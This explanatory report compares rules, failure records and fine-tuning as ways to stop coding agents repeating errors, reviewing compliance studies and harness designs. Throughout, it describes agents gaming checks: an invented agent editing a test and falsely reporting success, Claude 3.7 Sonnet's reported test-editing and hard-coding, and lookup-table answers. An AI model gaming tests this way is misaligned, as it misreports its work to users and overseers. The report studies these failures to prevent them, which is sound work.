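# Rules, Examples of Past Failures and Fine-Tuning as Ways to Stop AI Models Repeating Errors

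## What are the three methods, and what counts as fixing a repeated error?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. An agent is a model with tools that let it read files, run programs and act on the results in a loop. Models and agents often repeat a mistake after somebody has corrected it. Developers and users have three main remedies: writing a rule against the mistake, showing the model a record of the failure, or training the model further on examples of better behaviour. Any user can try the first two, but the third requires access to the model's training.

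### Why a correction disappears

A model's weights and context determine what it does, apart from some randomness in its choice of words. The weights are the numbers inside the model. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while people use the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the field, describes them as the strengths of the connections between the network's nodes. The context is the text the model reads before it answers: its instructions, the conversation so far, and any files and tool results. A program called the harness assembles this text, runs the model's tool calls and feeds back the results. A session is one continuous run of a model with one growing context.

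When a user types "don't do that again", the sentence is added to the context, which the model reads before each later answer, but the model's weights don't change. A new session starts with a new context that doesn't include the sentence, so the model is the same as it was before the correction. According to Anthropic's documentation, every session of its coding agent, Claude Code, begins with a fresh context. A correction can also be lost during a session, because Claude Code can compact a long conversation to save space, and an instruction given only in conversation may not be kept.

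A correction therefore outlasts its session only if it is stored somewhere the next session will draw on. That can be a file the harness loads, a memory store (saved records or lessons that the harness can retrieve), or the model's weights. Claude Code loads a file called CLAUDE.md, which people write, along with notes the model writes for itself when users correct it. Anthropic advises adding to CLAUDE.md when Claude makes the same mistake a second time.

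Many developers seem to work this way. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 99 practitioners who use rule files with AI programming tools. About 78% reported changing their rules mainly to correct AI errors, typically by adding a new prohibition. In the change histories of real projects, however, the most common reasons for a change were to add context or expand existing content.

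### One error, three corrections

This report uses an invented example throughout. A user asks a coding agent to make a failing test suite pass. The suite is a set of small programs that run the code on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. In one test, the function that calculates shipping costs should return 12 for a three-kilogram parcel but returns 10. The agent changes the 12 to a 10 in the test file and reports that all tests pass, but the shop still undercharges its customers.

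The example is invented, but Anthropic reported real cases of this behaviour in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. The model sometimes modified problematic tests to match its code's output, but more often it returned the expected test values directly instead of writing a general solution. Both typically happened after the model had tried and failed several times to fix the problem properly.

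As a rule, the correction is one line in the instruction file: "Do not change tests to make them pass."

The failure record is the trace of what happened: the user's request, the edit from 12 to 10, the passing test suite and the wrong invoices. The harness places this trace in the context before the next task of the same kind. If the agent then behaves differently, this is in-context learning, which means that examples in the context changed its behavior while its weights stayed the same.

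The third correction is a set of transcripts, perhaps several hundred, in which an agent faces a failing test, finds the fault in the function and repairs it. A developer uses them for fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's weights. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to each successive piece of text in the transcripts, and so learns to produce what they contain.

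Reinforcement learning, the other common kind of fine-tuning, doesn't give the model a transcript to copy. The model attempts a task many times, a program or a judge scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score depends only on whether the tests pass, an agent that edits the tests scores as high as one that repairs the code. Training then reinforces both behaviours, so it can cause a repeated error as well as fix one. Anthropic traced the behaviour of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to this cause. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raises the rate at which models exploit loopholes in a task's specification.

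### Form and place are separate choices

The three methods differ in both the form of the correction and where it is placed. A correction can be a general statement or a concrete case, and it can be placed in the model's context or in its weights. This gives four possible combinations.

| | In the context | In the weights |
|---|---|---|
| General statement | The line "Do not change tests to make them pass" in an instruction file | Training on documents that state and explain the rule, or training the model to act as though it had just read the rule |
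| Concrete case | The record of the shipping-cost failure, or a demonstration of a proper repair | Fine-tuning on the corrected transcripts |

People tend to forget the top right cell, rules taught through training. AI developers write documents that state how their models should behave, known as model specs or constitutions, and can train on them. One technique is context distillation. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which a "teacher" model gets the prompt plus extra context, such as an instruction, while a "student" model gets only the prompt and writes its own response. Training then compares the probabilities that the two models assign to each token (a word or part of one) and moves the student's towards the teacher's. Afterwards the student behaves roughly as if the instruction were present. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context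 Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues with applying context distillation to a constitution in 2021.

Context distillation changes where a correction is stored but not its content. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) instead keeps the location and the underlying history the same and varies the form. The agent receives material from related past runs either as plain records of actions and outcomes or as a text that a model has written from them, in one version under the heading "Avoidance Rules".

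If a team finds that fine-tuning on transcripts works better than putting a rule in the context, it cannot tell whether the improvement came from using concrete cases instead of a general statement or from training the weights instead of adding to the context. Some methods also combine general statements with concrete cases, such as reinforcement learning in which a judge scores each attempt against a written rule.

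The table does not cover hard blocks. Anthropic tells users that Claude treats CLAUDE.md as context, with no guarantee of strict compliance. For an action that must never happen, Anthropic recommends a hook, a script that runs at a fixed point regardless of what the model does. A hook that blocks every write to the test folder would stop the agent from editing tests, but it would not change the agent's tendency to do so, and it would prevent anyone from using the agent to write tests.

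### What a fix has to achieve

Programmers often count an error as fixed only if it never happens again. Hashimoto (2026), in *My AI Adoption Journey*, describes engineering a solution after each error "such that the agent never makes that mistake again". Each line in the instruction file for his project Ghostty addresses one bad behaviour, and he reports that the file almost completely resolved them all. This is useful testimony from an experienced engineer, but he gives no counts. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* says the weakness of relying on rules alone is that the agent "never finds out whether they work".

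Telling whether a fix worked takes several measures. Suppose a team runs the agent 50 times on each of six kinds of task, both before and after adding the rule about tests. The numbers here are invented.

| Measure | What the team counts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence, same task | Agent edits the shipping-cost test | 30 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Recurrence, close variant | Agent edits a test in a different project | 30 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
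| Recurrence, distant variant | Agent loosens a data-quality check so that a faulty report goes through | 25 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| Over-application | Agent leaves a wrong test alone although the user asked for its correction | 2 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Side effects | Agent fails an unrelated task | 5 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Persistence | Agent edits the shipping-cost test, thirty sessions later | 30 of 50 | 15 of 50 |

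The rule does very well on the first row, where it cuts the recurrence rate, the share of fresh opportunities on which the known error happens again, from 60% to 2%. Even zero recurrences in 50 runs would not show that the error never happens, because a true rate of nearly 6% would still be compatible with that result at the usual 95% confidence level.

The choice of denominator also matters. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) reports a repeat rate that divides repeated wrong answers by all wrong answers. If an agent gives 40 wrong answers in 100, 20 of them repeats, and a fix halves both numbers, that repeat rate stays at 50%, while recurrence per opportunity falls from 20% to 10%. Counts without a comparison are even harder to interpret. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) describes a 500-task run in which an agent system for education received new lessons after its failures, but 115 of its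 142 failures still had a related failure later. The lessons did not end the errors, and without a matching run that had no lessons, it is unknown how many they prevented.

The second and third rows test how far the fix generalizes. The distant variant is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the cases for which the team wrote the rule. It contains no test file, but the error is still weakening a check to get a pass. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests repetition and transfer separately in simulated homes. In one family of tasks, the agent's history contains a failed attempt to open a locked drawer, and the agent must then avoid that drawer. In another, the history shows corrections that put a knife and a spoon in a drawer, and the agent must work out where a fork goes. The benchmark's Error Recurrence Rate divides the number of distinct recurrences in each episode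 by the number of decisions that depended on memory, caps the result at one, and averages over episodes.

Research on model editing, which changes single facts in the weights, uses similar measures. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) lists three. Reliability is whether the model gives the new answer to the original question, generalizability is whether it also does so when the question is reworded, and locality is whether its answers to unrelated questions stay the same. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) still uses the same three. In one example, an edit teaches a model whom the photographer Grete Stern married. The model must then say who her spouse was and, for locality, when a clock tower in London was built.

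In that field, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that editing methods with reported success of about 96% corrected only 38.5% of a model's wrong answers under realistic conditions. Much of the gap came from the older tests, which fed the model the correct answer piece by piece as it wrote and cut off its output at the right length. The models were small and are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but testing a fix only where it has the most help can still make it look more effective than it is.

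A rule that is too broad leads to over-application, where the agent follows the rule in cases it shouldn't cover. Tests are sometimes wrong, and the agent should then correct them. In the invented figures, the agent now leaves a wrong test in place in 20 of 50 cases, up from 2, so the team has replaced one error with another.

Side effects appear in work that seems unrelated to the original error. The invented rise from 5 failures to 8 could easily be chance, so this measure needs more runs than the others. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) gives a real case. Many past runs had independently produced a lesson on fetching long lists page by page: "loop until fewer than the page limit are returned." The agent assumed a limit of 20 items, but the service returned 5 by default, so the agent stopped after the first page and failed a task it had passed without the lesson. After the developers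 reworded the lesson by hand, the agent passed the task again.

Persistence is whether the fix is still there later. A model can fail to find a saved note. Claude Code, for example, loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first, of the index to its self-written notes. Changes to the weights can also be lost. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, average success fell to about 10%.

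### Obeying the letter

The agent can do well on the first row without improving the code. After reading the rule, it leaves the test file alone and adds a line to the shipping function that returns 12 if the weight is three kilograms. The test passes, but a four-kilogram parcel still gets the wrong price. This is superficial compliance, behaviour that satisfies the wording of a rule or the cases tested while the underlying tendency remains.

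Suppose the agent hard-coded the answer in 2 of the 50 original runs and in 25 of the 50 runs after the rule. Test-editing has fallen from 60% to 2%, but the share of runs in which the agent passes by either test-editing or hard-coding has fallen only from 64% to 52%.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists changing tests or expected outputs ("test-oracle tampering") separately from writing code to fit the particular tests the agent can see ("visible-test overfitting"). The rule in the example forbids only tampering. *SpecBench* (2026) documents agents that stored the answers to the visible tests in lookup tables instead of building the software.

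An attempt can score low without being superficial. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), the instructions forbid the agent to modify the test file, and some test files demand two different outputs for the same input, so no honest program can pass. The study's judge counts hard-coded answers as a hack but accepts an ordinary implementation even when it is wrong or incomplete. By that standard, an agent that tries and fails the tests has complied with the rule better than one that passes them by adding a special case, but the test results alone are not enough to tell the two apart.

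## How reliably do models follow rules written into their instructions?

Written rules are easiest to study in coding agents, because developers keep the rules in files that researchers can read and change. Claude Code loads a file called CLAUDE.md, and many other agents load a similar one called AGENTS.md, which more than 60,000 open-source projects now include. Recent agents follow most rules most of the time, but there is much less evidence that this makes their work more successful.

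### Where the rules come from

Cai and colleagues collected 7,310 rules from 83 open-source projects. The largest groups cover workflow and testing. Their survey found that most developers change rules to correct AI errors. Of the practitioners surveyed, 72% said they let an AI draft their rules and then edit the draft, and 48% said they add a rule only when the AI makes a mistake (they could choose several answers).

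In the projects' change histories, however, only 32 of the 504 rule changes with a clear reason (about 6%) corrected an error. Cai and colleagues suggest that developers remember frustrating errors better than routine additions. The histories may also undercount corrections, because developers who add a rule in annoyance don't always record why.

In 22 of the 32 corrections, the developer added a new rule instead of editing an old one. The finding that such rules are usually prohibitions is partly circular, because the researchers classified a change as a correction if it introduced a "do not" or came with a message about a fix. The histories do show that rule files tend to grow, with additions making up between 50% and 80% of all changes in most categories.

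### How often agents obey

In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) gave Claude Code an arbitrary rule to begin every new or changed function with the comment "// @tracked". Without the rule, the agent never wrote this comment in 1,669 functions, so any compliance must come from the rule. With the rule in CLAUDE.md, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied in only roughly 60% to 68% of functions, depending on how McMillan arranged the file, even though the rule is trivial to understand and carry out.

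Most real rules are less arbitrary, which makes obedience harder to measure. An agent that follows "run the tests before you finish" might have run them anyway. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) checked what agents did by default by running tasks on nine models with the rule left out. They labelled some rules from these runs and the rest from other annotations. They then scored 12 models on 60 coding tasks, each with several user turns and 25 to 35 rules.

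The models followed 72% to 86% of all the rules that the researchers could score, but only 66% to 79% of those that went against default behaviour. Every model did worse on these rules, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points. The lower figures are the relevant ones for correcting errors, because someone who writes a rule after a repeated mistake is asking the agent to depart from its default.

These percentages are rough. A language model helped decide 87% of the verdicts, and when the researchers tried a different judge on a sample, the two judges agreed in only 62% of the cases where both gave a clear verdict, so a model's exact score depends a good deal on the judge. The gap between against-default rules and the rest is more reliable, because all 12 models also show it on the rules that only programs scored. The gap averages 13 points on those rules, although they are a different mix from the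 full set.

Cai and colleagues measured compliance with 160 rules in real projects by comparing the code that developers saved just before adding or editing a rule with the code they saved just after. Average compliance rose from 49% to 72%. It peaked at 76% in the same commit (a saved set of changes) as the rule change and fell to about 65% four or five commits later. Some of the rise may not be due to the agent, because a developer who cares enough to write a rule may also fix the code by hand.

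### Obeying the rules and doing better work

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether instruction files help agents finish real programming tasks. The team, most of them at ETH Zurich, ran four combinations of agent and model: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with a small open model.

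The researchers took 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark built from real bug reports in popular Python projects. Those projects had no instruction files, so each agent generated its own. Another 138 tasks came from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had already written a file. Each agent attempted these tasks once without a file, once with a generated file and once with the developers' file. An attempt succeeded if the agent's code passed all the tests.

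The files clearly changed what the agents did. With a file present, they ran more tests, and searched and read more of the code. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't. Projects whose files mention uv are presumably the ones that use it, so the file may not account for the whole difference.

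Success rates hardly changed. Compared with having no file, generated files lowered them by 0.5% on SWE-bench Lite and 2% on the other tasks, while developer-written files raised them by 2.4%. None of these differences is statistically significant, but developer-written files did significantly better than generated ones. Generated files also raised the cost of a task by 20% on one set and 23% on the other. Developer-written files raised it by at most 19%, so the study's headline figure of "over 20%" applies only to generated files. The extra cost came from more steps and, in the GPT models, more reasoning.

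Khatri (2026, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*) made a similar comparison with newer models on 17 tasks from three projects. The agents received either no file, the full AGENTS.md, or a set of topic pages to consult when needed. Over 288 runs, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 passed 53% of the time with no file, 56% with the full file and 56% with topic pages. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 59%, 57% and 53% of the time, respectively. The study is too small to rule out a modest benefit. Khatri calculates that a study of this size would miss a 30-point effect 43% of the time, and that reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks.

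Khatri's analysis of the failures is more informative than the pass rates. In one task, the agent's code should have renewed a login token before it expired, but instead it retried after a failure. In another, the agent built the whole optimisation the task called for but introduced a bug. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked skill in these cases, and that no fact in an instruction file would have supplied it.

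One file did contain a fact the agent needed, a warning that the project's full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per run without the file, 2.44 times with it and 1.67 times with the topic pages. It finished about a quarter sooner with either the file or the topic pages. Khatri found this after the fact in only five tasks, and Codex was no faster with the file. Still, the result suggests that a rule can tell an agent something that would be slow to discover, but can't make it a better programmer.

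Rules can also change code a lot without making it more correct. In *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a simple coding agent hand-written rules from a public collection. On 100 tasks from the benchmark BigCodeBench, the best model without rules passed 47% and the best model with them passed 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the average program grew from 36 lines to 69.

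The same researchers then had a language model rewrite the rules repeatedly and kept the versions that produced the shortest code without losing correctness. In one set-up, the resulting rules cut code length by over 60% without lowering the pass rate. Rules can therefore have a large effect on what they target, provided somebody measures it and revises the rules based on the results.

Passing tests is only one reason to write a rule, so the disappointing pass rates are an incomplete measure of whether rules work. A team may also want the agent to use a certain tool or leave certain files alone, and the tests may not check for either. A rule against editing tests could even lower the apparent success rate, because the agent could no longer pass by changing the tests. These studies also tested whole instruction files, and none counted how often a known error came back after somebody wrote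 a rule against it.

### A rule that has to last a whole session

In McMillan's experiment, compliance also fell as the agent wrote more code. The odds that the agent followed the rule (the ratio of compliance to non-compliance) dropped by an average of 5.6% with each additional function. At that rate, an agent that starts at 80% compliance, or odds of four to one, would fall to about 63% after fifteen more functions.

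The real decline was less regular than this. When the agent built an analytics dashboard, it marked 98% of the component functions (pieces of the page) among its first three functions, 66% of those from the fourth to the fifteenth, and 14% of those after that. When it added a login system, the rate did not decline steadily. McMillan had not planned to test for the decline and noticed it during the analysis, so the result needs to be replicated. It did appear again on a second codebase and with another model, Claude Opus 4.6.

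In sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function. After that, the agent went back and forth between following the rule and omitting it, complying 55% of the time. This pattern only partly fits the idea that the agent gradually forgets the rule, and McMillan does not reach a conclusion about the cause.

Compliance with a rule that must hold throughout a session should be measured by the share of sessions with no omissions, not by average compliance. Of 1,150 sessions with the rule, 756 contained at least one omission. Judging by the counts for each task, nearly all the sessions without omissions were on two small tasks that needed only about one function each. Of the 690 longer sessions, at most 16 had no omissions.

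The harm from an occasional lapse depends on the rule. A few missing comments matter little, but a single edited test can hide a bug. An agent that follows a rule 99% of the time still has about a 40% chance of breaking it at least once in 50 opportunities, if lapses are independent. An instruction file alone is therefore a poor safeguard against an error that must never happen.

McMillan recommends scripts that show the agent the rule again during the session, and automatic checks afterwards. This seems reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it. The agent worked through each session from a single request, with no further input from a user. In ordinary use, the user may repeat the rule or the harness may shorten the conversation, and either could change the rate of decline.

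### More rules, more violations

McMillan found that the length of an instruction file had no detectable effect on compliance with the "@tracked" rule, which was 60% with the shortest CLAUDE.md (25 lines) and 64% with the longest (500 lines). Moving the rule within the file, splitting the instructions over several files and adding a contrary instruction to a second file also had no detectable effect. The evidence for no effect is good for length and contradiction, but the experiment can't exclude differences of up to about six percentage points for position and splitting.

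Studies of how many rules models can follow at once report worse results. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) varied the number of rules from 10 to 160, along with their format and their place in the prompt. *Instruction Capacity* (2026), a review of such research, reports that when researchers gave five models 80 rules and used a program to check the answers, almost every answer from every model broke at least one rule, however the rules were presented.

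These findings can be reconciled because McMillan scored one rule in a file of varying length, while a violation-free answer has to satisfy every rule. Suppose a model follows each rule with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then follows all *n* rules with probability *p*ⁿ, which is under 2% when *p* = 0.95 and *n* = 80. A model can therefore break at least one rule in nearly every answer while following any particular rule 95% of the time.

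Models may also follow each rule less reliably as the list grows. *Prompt Design at Scale* describes a 2025 experiment by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, who asked 20 models to include between 10 and 500 given keywords in a text. The strongest models held steady up to a point and then declined more sharply. Those models are now old, so the point at which they declined is weak evidence about current ones.

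Keyword tests also use much simpler rules than real projects do. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), which also tested several instructions at once, covered keywords, character counts and formatting, but not conditional rules or multi-step procedures. Instructions from real agent applications seem to be harder to follow. According to *Instruction Capacity*, the best model on the AgentIF benchmark fully satisfied fewer than 30% of the instructions, and models struggled most with complicated conditions and tool descriptions.

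When a team adds a rule after every mistake, each new rule probably won't make the agent much less likely to follow any one existing rule, at least in files of ordinary size. But the chance that the agent follows every rule in the file keeps falling. The team should decide which rules must not be broken and enforce those in a way that doesn't rely on the file.

### The kind of rule and its place in the prompt

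Huang and colleagues found moderate differences in how often models followed different kinds of rule. Models did worst on rules about the form of their output, following 71% of them, and best on numerical limits, following 83%. They followed 76% of workflow rules, such as checking the code after a change. They followed mild preferences more often than firm commands, probably because many of these preferences match what models do anyway.

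An agent reads instructions in the system prompt written by an application's developer, a project's instruction file, the user's message, and the descriptions of tools and skills (reusable sets of instructions for a kind of task). Huang and colleagues compared these sources by giving nine older models pairs of contradictory style rules, putting each rule in a different place and then swapping them. The models followed the system prompt, the project file and the user's message about equally often. They usually followed all three over tool descriptions, and they followed skill descriptions least often.

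This result applies to rules that conflict. When rules didn't conflict, models followed 79% of those in project files and 74% of those in system prompts, but the researchers put different rules in each place, which may explain the difference. Without a conflict, a correction in AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md appears to be followed at least as often as one in the system prompt. The conflict test used only four pairs of rules, and only six of the nine models matched the overall order exactly.

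### Does the wording matter?

People often advise phrasing rules positively, on the theory that naming a forbidden action makes a model more likely to take it. This is somewhat plausible, because a language model continues the text it receives, and "Do not change tests" puts the idea of changing tests into that text.

If this effect were large in current models, they should break prohibitions more often than positive instructions. Huang and colleagues found that models broke 20.8% of the rules that forbade an action or set a maximum, and 23.8% of those that required an action or set a minimum. These results show no sign of a large effect, but they are indirect evidence because the two groups contain different rules. A proper test would give the same model both a positive and a negative wording of each rule.

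In the shipping example, the positive instruction "Repair the function so that it returns the right price for every weight" tells the agent what to do and rules out hard-coding as well as test-editing. It might well work better than the original prohibition because it covers more of the error, regardless of how naming forbidden things affects the agent.

Advice to write specific rules is just as common. Cai and colleagues recommend tying a rule to a clear trigger, for instance by requiring an update to a particular document whenever a particular folder changes. They point out that compliance with rules about managing software dependencies rose from 33% to 98% after an update, while compliance with documentation rules rose only from 34% to 40%. They attribute the poor result to broad wording. But they had already removed every rule that a simple script couldn't check, so the remaining documentation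 rules can't have been very vague. Agents may just tend to neglect documentation.

Cai and colleagues also found that more than 60% of developers' changes to rules about security or performance were deletions. Developers may have deleted these rules because the wording was vague, as in "write secure code", or because they had moved the requirements into other tools. The deletions alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

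Giving the reason for a rule should help an agent apply it sensibly in cases the writer didn't foresee. For example, an agent that knows why it should leave tests alone is more likely to recognise a test that is actually wrong. However, the experiments on instruction files don't test this. McMillan told the agent in every condition that an internal audit system required the "@tracked" comment, and the agent still omitted it about a third of the time. Stating a reason therefore doesn't guarantee compliance, but we can't tell whether it helped, because no condition left the reason out.

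### Turning a rule into a check

A program can enforce some rules directly. *EVIACT* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares enforcing rules with giving them as advice in an agent that repairs software bugs. The system has three checks. It first uses the error report to pick out the three most suspicious pieces of code and lets the agent edit only those. It then rejects any repair that doesn't compile. Finally, it runs the full test suite only after the repair passes the tests that exposed the bug. If those tests keep failing, it sends the agent back to look for the bug elsewhere.

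In the advisory version, the agent saw the result of every check but could ignore it. Both versions used DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. The agent solved 81.0% of the tasks with enforcement, 72.7% with advice and about 68% with no checks. Most of the improvement therefore came from making the agent act on the results, and the rest from showing them. Enforcement was also cheaper, at about one cent per task instead of three.

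Enforcement didn't help in every case. Agents solved 42 tasks only with the enforced version and 11 only with the advisory one, where a task counts as solved if most of the repeated runs solved it. A hard restriction can keep an agent from reaching the right answer, for example when the bug lies outside the three suspicious pieces of code.

The advisory agent in this experiment received the actual outcome of each check, which is more help than it would get from an ordinary file like AGENTS.md, which contains only instructions written in advance. The study shows that an agent with the relevant evidence in its context often fails to act on it. Because the agent had this extra help, the study doesn't measure how much a team would gain by turning its written rules into enforced ones.

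Writing a check for every rule by hand would be tedious. *ContextCov* (2026) presents a system that generates the checks automatically from an instruction file. A language model helps restate each rule, and the system then sorts the rules into four groups by the kind of check they need. The examples below are invented.

| What the rule concerns | Example | How the system checks it |
|---|---|---|
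| The agent's actions | "Do not run the full test suite" | Intercepts the command before it runs |
| The text of the code | "Begin every function with this comment" | Analyses the structure of the code |
| Connections between parts of a program | "Display code must not import database code" | Traces the links between the parts |
| The meaning of a design | "Keep pricing decisions out of the display code" | Asks a language model to judge |

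The check in the last row still depends on a model's judgement, so it has the reliability problems that Huang and colleagues encountered. The checks in the other rows are exact once written, but if the system misinterprets a rule when it writes a check, it will enforce the wrong thing every time.

Cai and colleagues had three language models judge whether a simple script could check each of 1,077 rules by reading the saved files. The set left out deleted rules and soft guidelines. All three models agreed that a script could check 275 of the rules, about a quarter. This strict standard excludes rules that require running the code, such as "all tests must pass", which a harness can check easily. The share of enforceable rules is therefore higher, but many rules in real projects will remain advice.

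Passing a check is evidence only about what the check measures. Meng and colleagues examined 100 repairs that had passed every test and judged 78 correct. Another 12 had passed without solving the general problem, in some cases by hard-coding the expected behaviour, and the researchers couldn't decide about the remaining 10.

In the shipping example, a program can easily detect a change to the test file. It can also run the function on weights the agent hasn't seen, which would expose a special case for three kilograms. But it can't determine whether the test itself is wrong. Somebody who knows what the shop meant to charge has to judge that, because the information may not be in either the code or the test.

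## Does showing a model a failure help it avoid that failure?

When an agent's action fails, the harness usually adds the action and the error message to the context, so that the model can see what went wrong before it tries again. But in the most direct test, which used very small models, recording a failed action made the model more likely to repeat that action. Some much larger models also do worse after seeing failed attempts, though the strongest ones do only slightly worse. Showing a model wrong answers to other problems beside the right answers usually helps a little.

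### Measuring the effect of a failure record

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six models in a simulated office with twelve tools, such as ones for looking up contacts and adding calendar events. Each test item stops an agent's run just before a mistake. In one item, the right call looks up a contact with the argument "name", while the wrong call uses "contact_name", which the tool doesn't accept. Gumaan made the wrong calls by altering right ones, so every model faced the same kinds of mistake.

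The models didn't have to write anything in this test. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so a researcher can feed it a fixed string and calculate how probable the model finds it. Gumaan did this twice for each wrong call, first with the context as it stood before the attempt, and then with the failed call and its error message added. The difference is the corrective gain:

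G = log p(failed call, before the attempt) − log p(same call, with the failure in the context)

G is positive if the record made the failed call less likely, as developers hope, and negative if it made the call more likely.

G was negative for all six models, with an average of about −17.4 nats. A nat is the unit of the natural logarithm, and a rise of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.72. A typical call was around 17 tokens long, and the average per token was −1.03 nats. Since e^1.03 is about 2.8, the record made each token of the failed call about 2.8 times as probable. (The paper describes this as a change in odds, but a difference between log-probabilities is strictly a ratio of probabilities.)

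Over a whole call, the factor compounds to roughly 35 million. Any particular string of 17 tokens starts out extremely improbable, so the factor alone is a poor guide to how often an agent would repeat itself. Two other measures are easier to interpret. Among four candidate calls (the failed one, the right one and two other wrong ones), the failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. If the model always picked the most probable next token (greedy decoding), it would have written the exact failed call in 0% of cases before the failure and 19% after it.

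The 19% is an average over six models with very different results. In this test, three models from the SmolLM2 family would have repeated the call word for word in 43%, 41% and 27% of cases. A Qwen2.5 model would have done so in 3%, and the other two never. The call became more probable in all six models, including the two that would never have repeated it.

The record of the failure made the right call more probable, by 4.3 nats on average, because copying favors anything similar to the context and the right call shares most of its tokens with the wrong one. But the wrong call gained about 13 nats more than that, so the record still shifted the models toward the wrong call.

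### Copying outweighs the error message

The models might have repeated the call because they misunderstood the error message, or because they tend to copy text that is already in front of them. To separate these explanations, Gumaan added a condition in which the same wrong call appears in the context, followed by a neutral reply. The reply acknowledges the call but doesn't say whether it worked. This gives two terms:

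Copying term = log p(call, after the call and a neutral reply) − log p(call, before the attempt)

Meaning term = log p(call, after the call and an error message) − log p(call, after the call and a neutral reply)

The two terms add up to −G, the whole rise in log-probability, because the neutral condition cancels out. The copying term averaged about 14.5 nats and the meaning term about 2.8, so copying accounts for 83% of the effect.

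If the error message had discouraged the call, the meaning term would have been negative. In the simulated office it was slightly positive, perhaps because the message mentions the tool and the argument again. Gumaan also tested three of the models on repairing short Python programs, using real interpreter errors. In this test the meaning term was slightly negative, so the error messages pushed the models slightly away from the faulty program. But the copying term was far larger, and the total effect was again close to one nat per token.

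Further tests on two of the models support this explanation. Making the error message shorter, or longer and more helpful, had no measurable effect on the probability of a repeat. Quoting the failed call inside the error message raised its log-probability by another 0.7 nats, and letting the same call fail twice raised it by 3.3. As a control, Gumaan put the failure of a different wrong call in the context instead. The original call's log-probability was then 13.7 nats lower than when its own failure was in the context, so most of the effect depends on the specific string.

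Earlier research has identified parts of language models, called induction heads, that match the current text to an earlier passage and copy what came next. Gumaan's results fit this mechanism, but the study didn't look inside the models to confirm it.

### What to do with the failed attempt

Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, choose its own actions on 24 office tasks with up to six steps each. The harness handled failed calls in six ways.

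| What the harness did after a failed call | Failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier failure | Runs that ended in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error message | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Kept both and told the model not to repeat a failed call | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Deleted the failed attempt | 80% | 67% | 33% |
| Replaced the call with a description of the failure | 16% | 8% | 33% |
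| Kept both but blocked the exact string at output | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Used the description and the block together | 7% | 4% | 33% |

The instruction not to repeat a failed call had no clear effect on repetition. The fall from 31% to 24% could easily be chance, and in the earlier test the instruction didn't change the probability of the failed call. This tests a prohibition more strictly than the previous section's comparison of rule types, because the forbidden text is already in the context. However, the model solved 14 of the 24 tasks with the instruction and only 10 without it, a difference that is probably real. Gumaan doesn't explain the difference, but the instruction may have made the model more careful.

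Deleting the failed attempt produced 2.6 times as many exact repeats as keeping it. Deletion restored the context in which the model had written the wrong call. Under greedy decoding, a model always gives the same output for the same input, so it wrote the wrong call again.

Replacing the failed call with a description of the failure worked much better against repetition, removing 76% of the rise in log-probability across the six models. The description said "attempt 1 failed", followed by the tool's name and the kind of error. On the two models where Gumaan tried it, "attempt 1 failed" alone worked at least as well, so the benefit came from removing the failed string. An agent presumably still needs the diagnosis to find the right call.

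With blocking, the harness keeps a list of failed calls and, whenever the model is one token away from completing one, the harness makes that last token impossible. This cut exact repeats from 31% to 8% but didn't lead to any more solved tasks. In one run, the model kept the same faulty call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument, so the text was different but the mistake was the same. The agent in the shipping example does something similar when it leaves the test alone and hard-codes the answer.

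Less repetition didn't lead to more success here, which is unsurprising because in 18% of its actions this tiny model wrote ordinary prose where the harness expected a tool call. No change to the record of failures will fix that. Small differences in the last column of the table also mean little, since the results cover only one model and 24 tasks.

### Whether to clear the context

Many practitioners recommend a fresh start after a failure, and Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, gives a mathematical argument for it. An attempt consists of several steps, and it succeeds only if every step does. In a clean context the whole attempt succeeds with probability p₀. After a failed attempt, the record of the failure stays in the context and raises the chance of an error at each step, so later attempts succeed with a lower probability p₁. The chance of at least one success in K attempts is then

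1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1)

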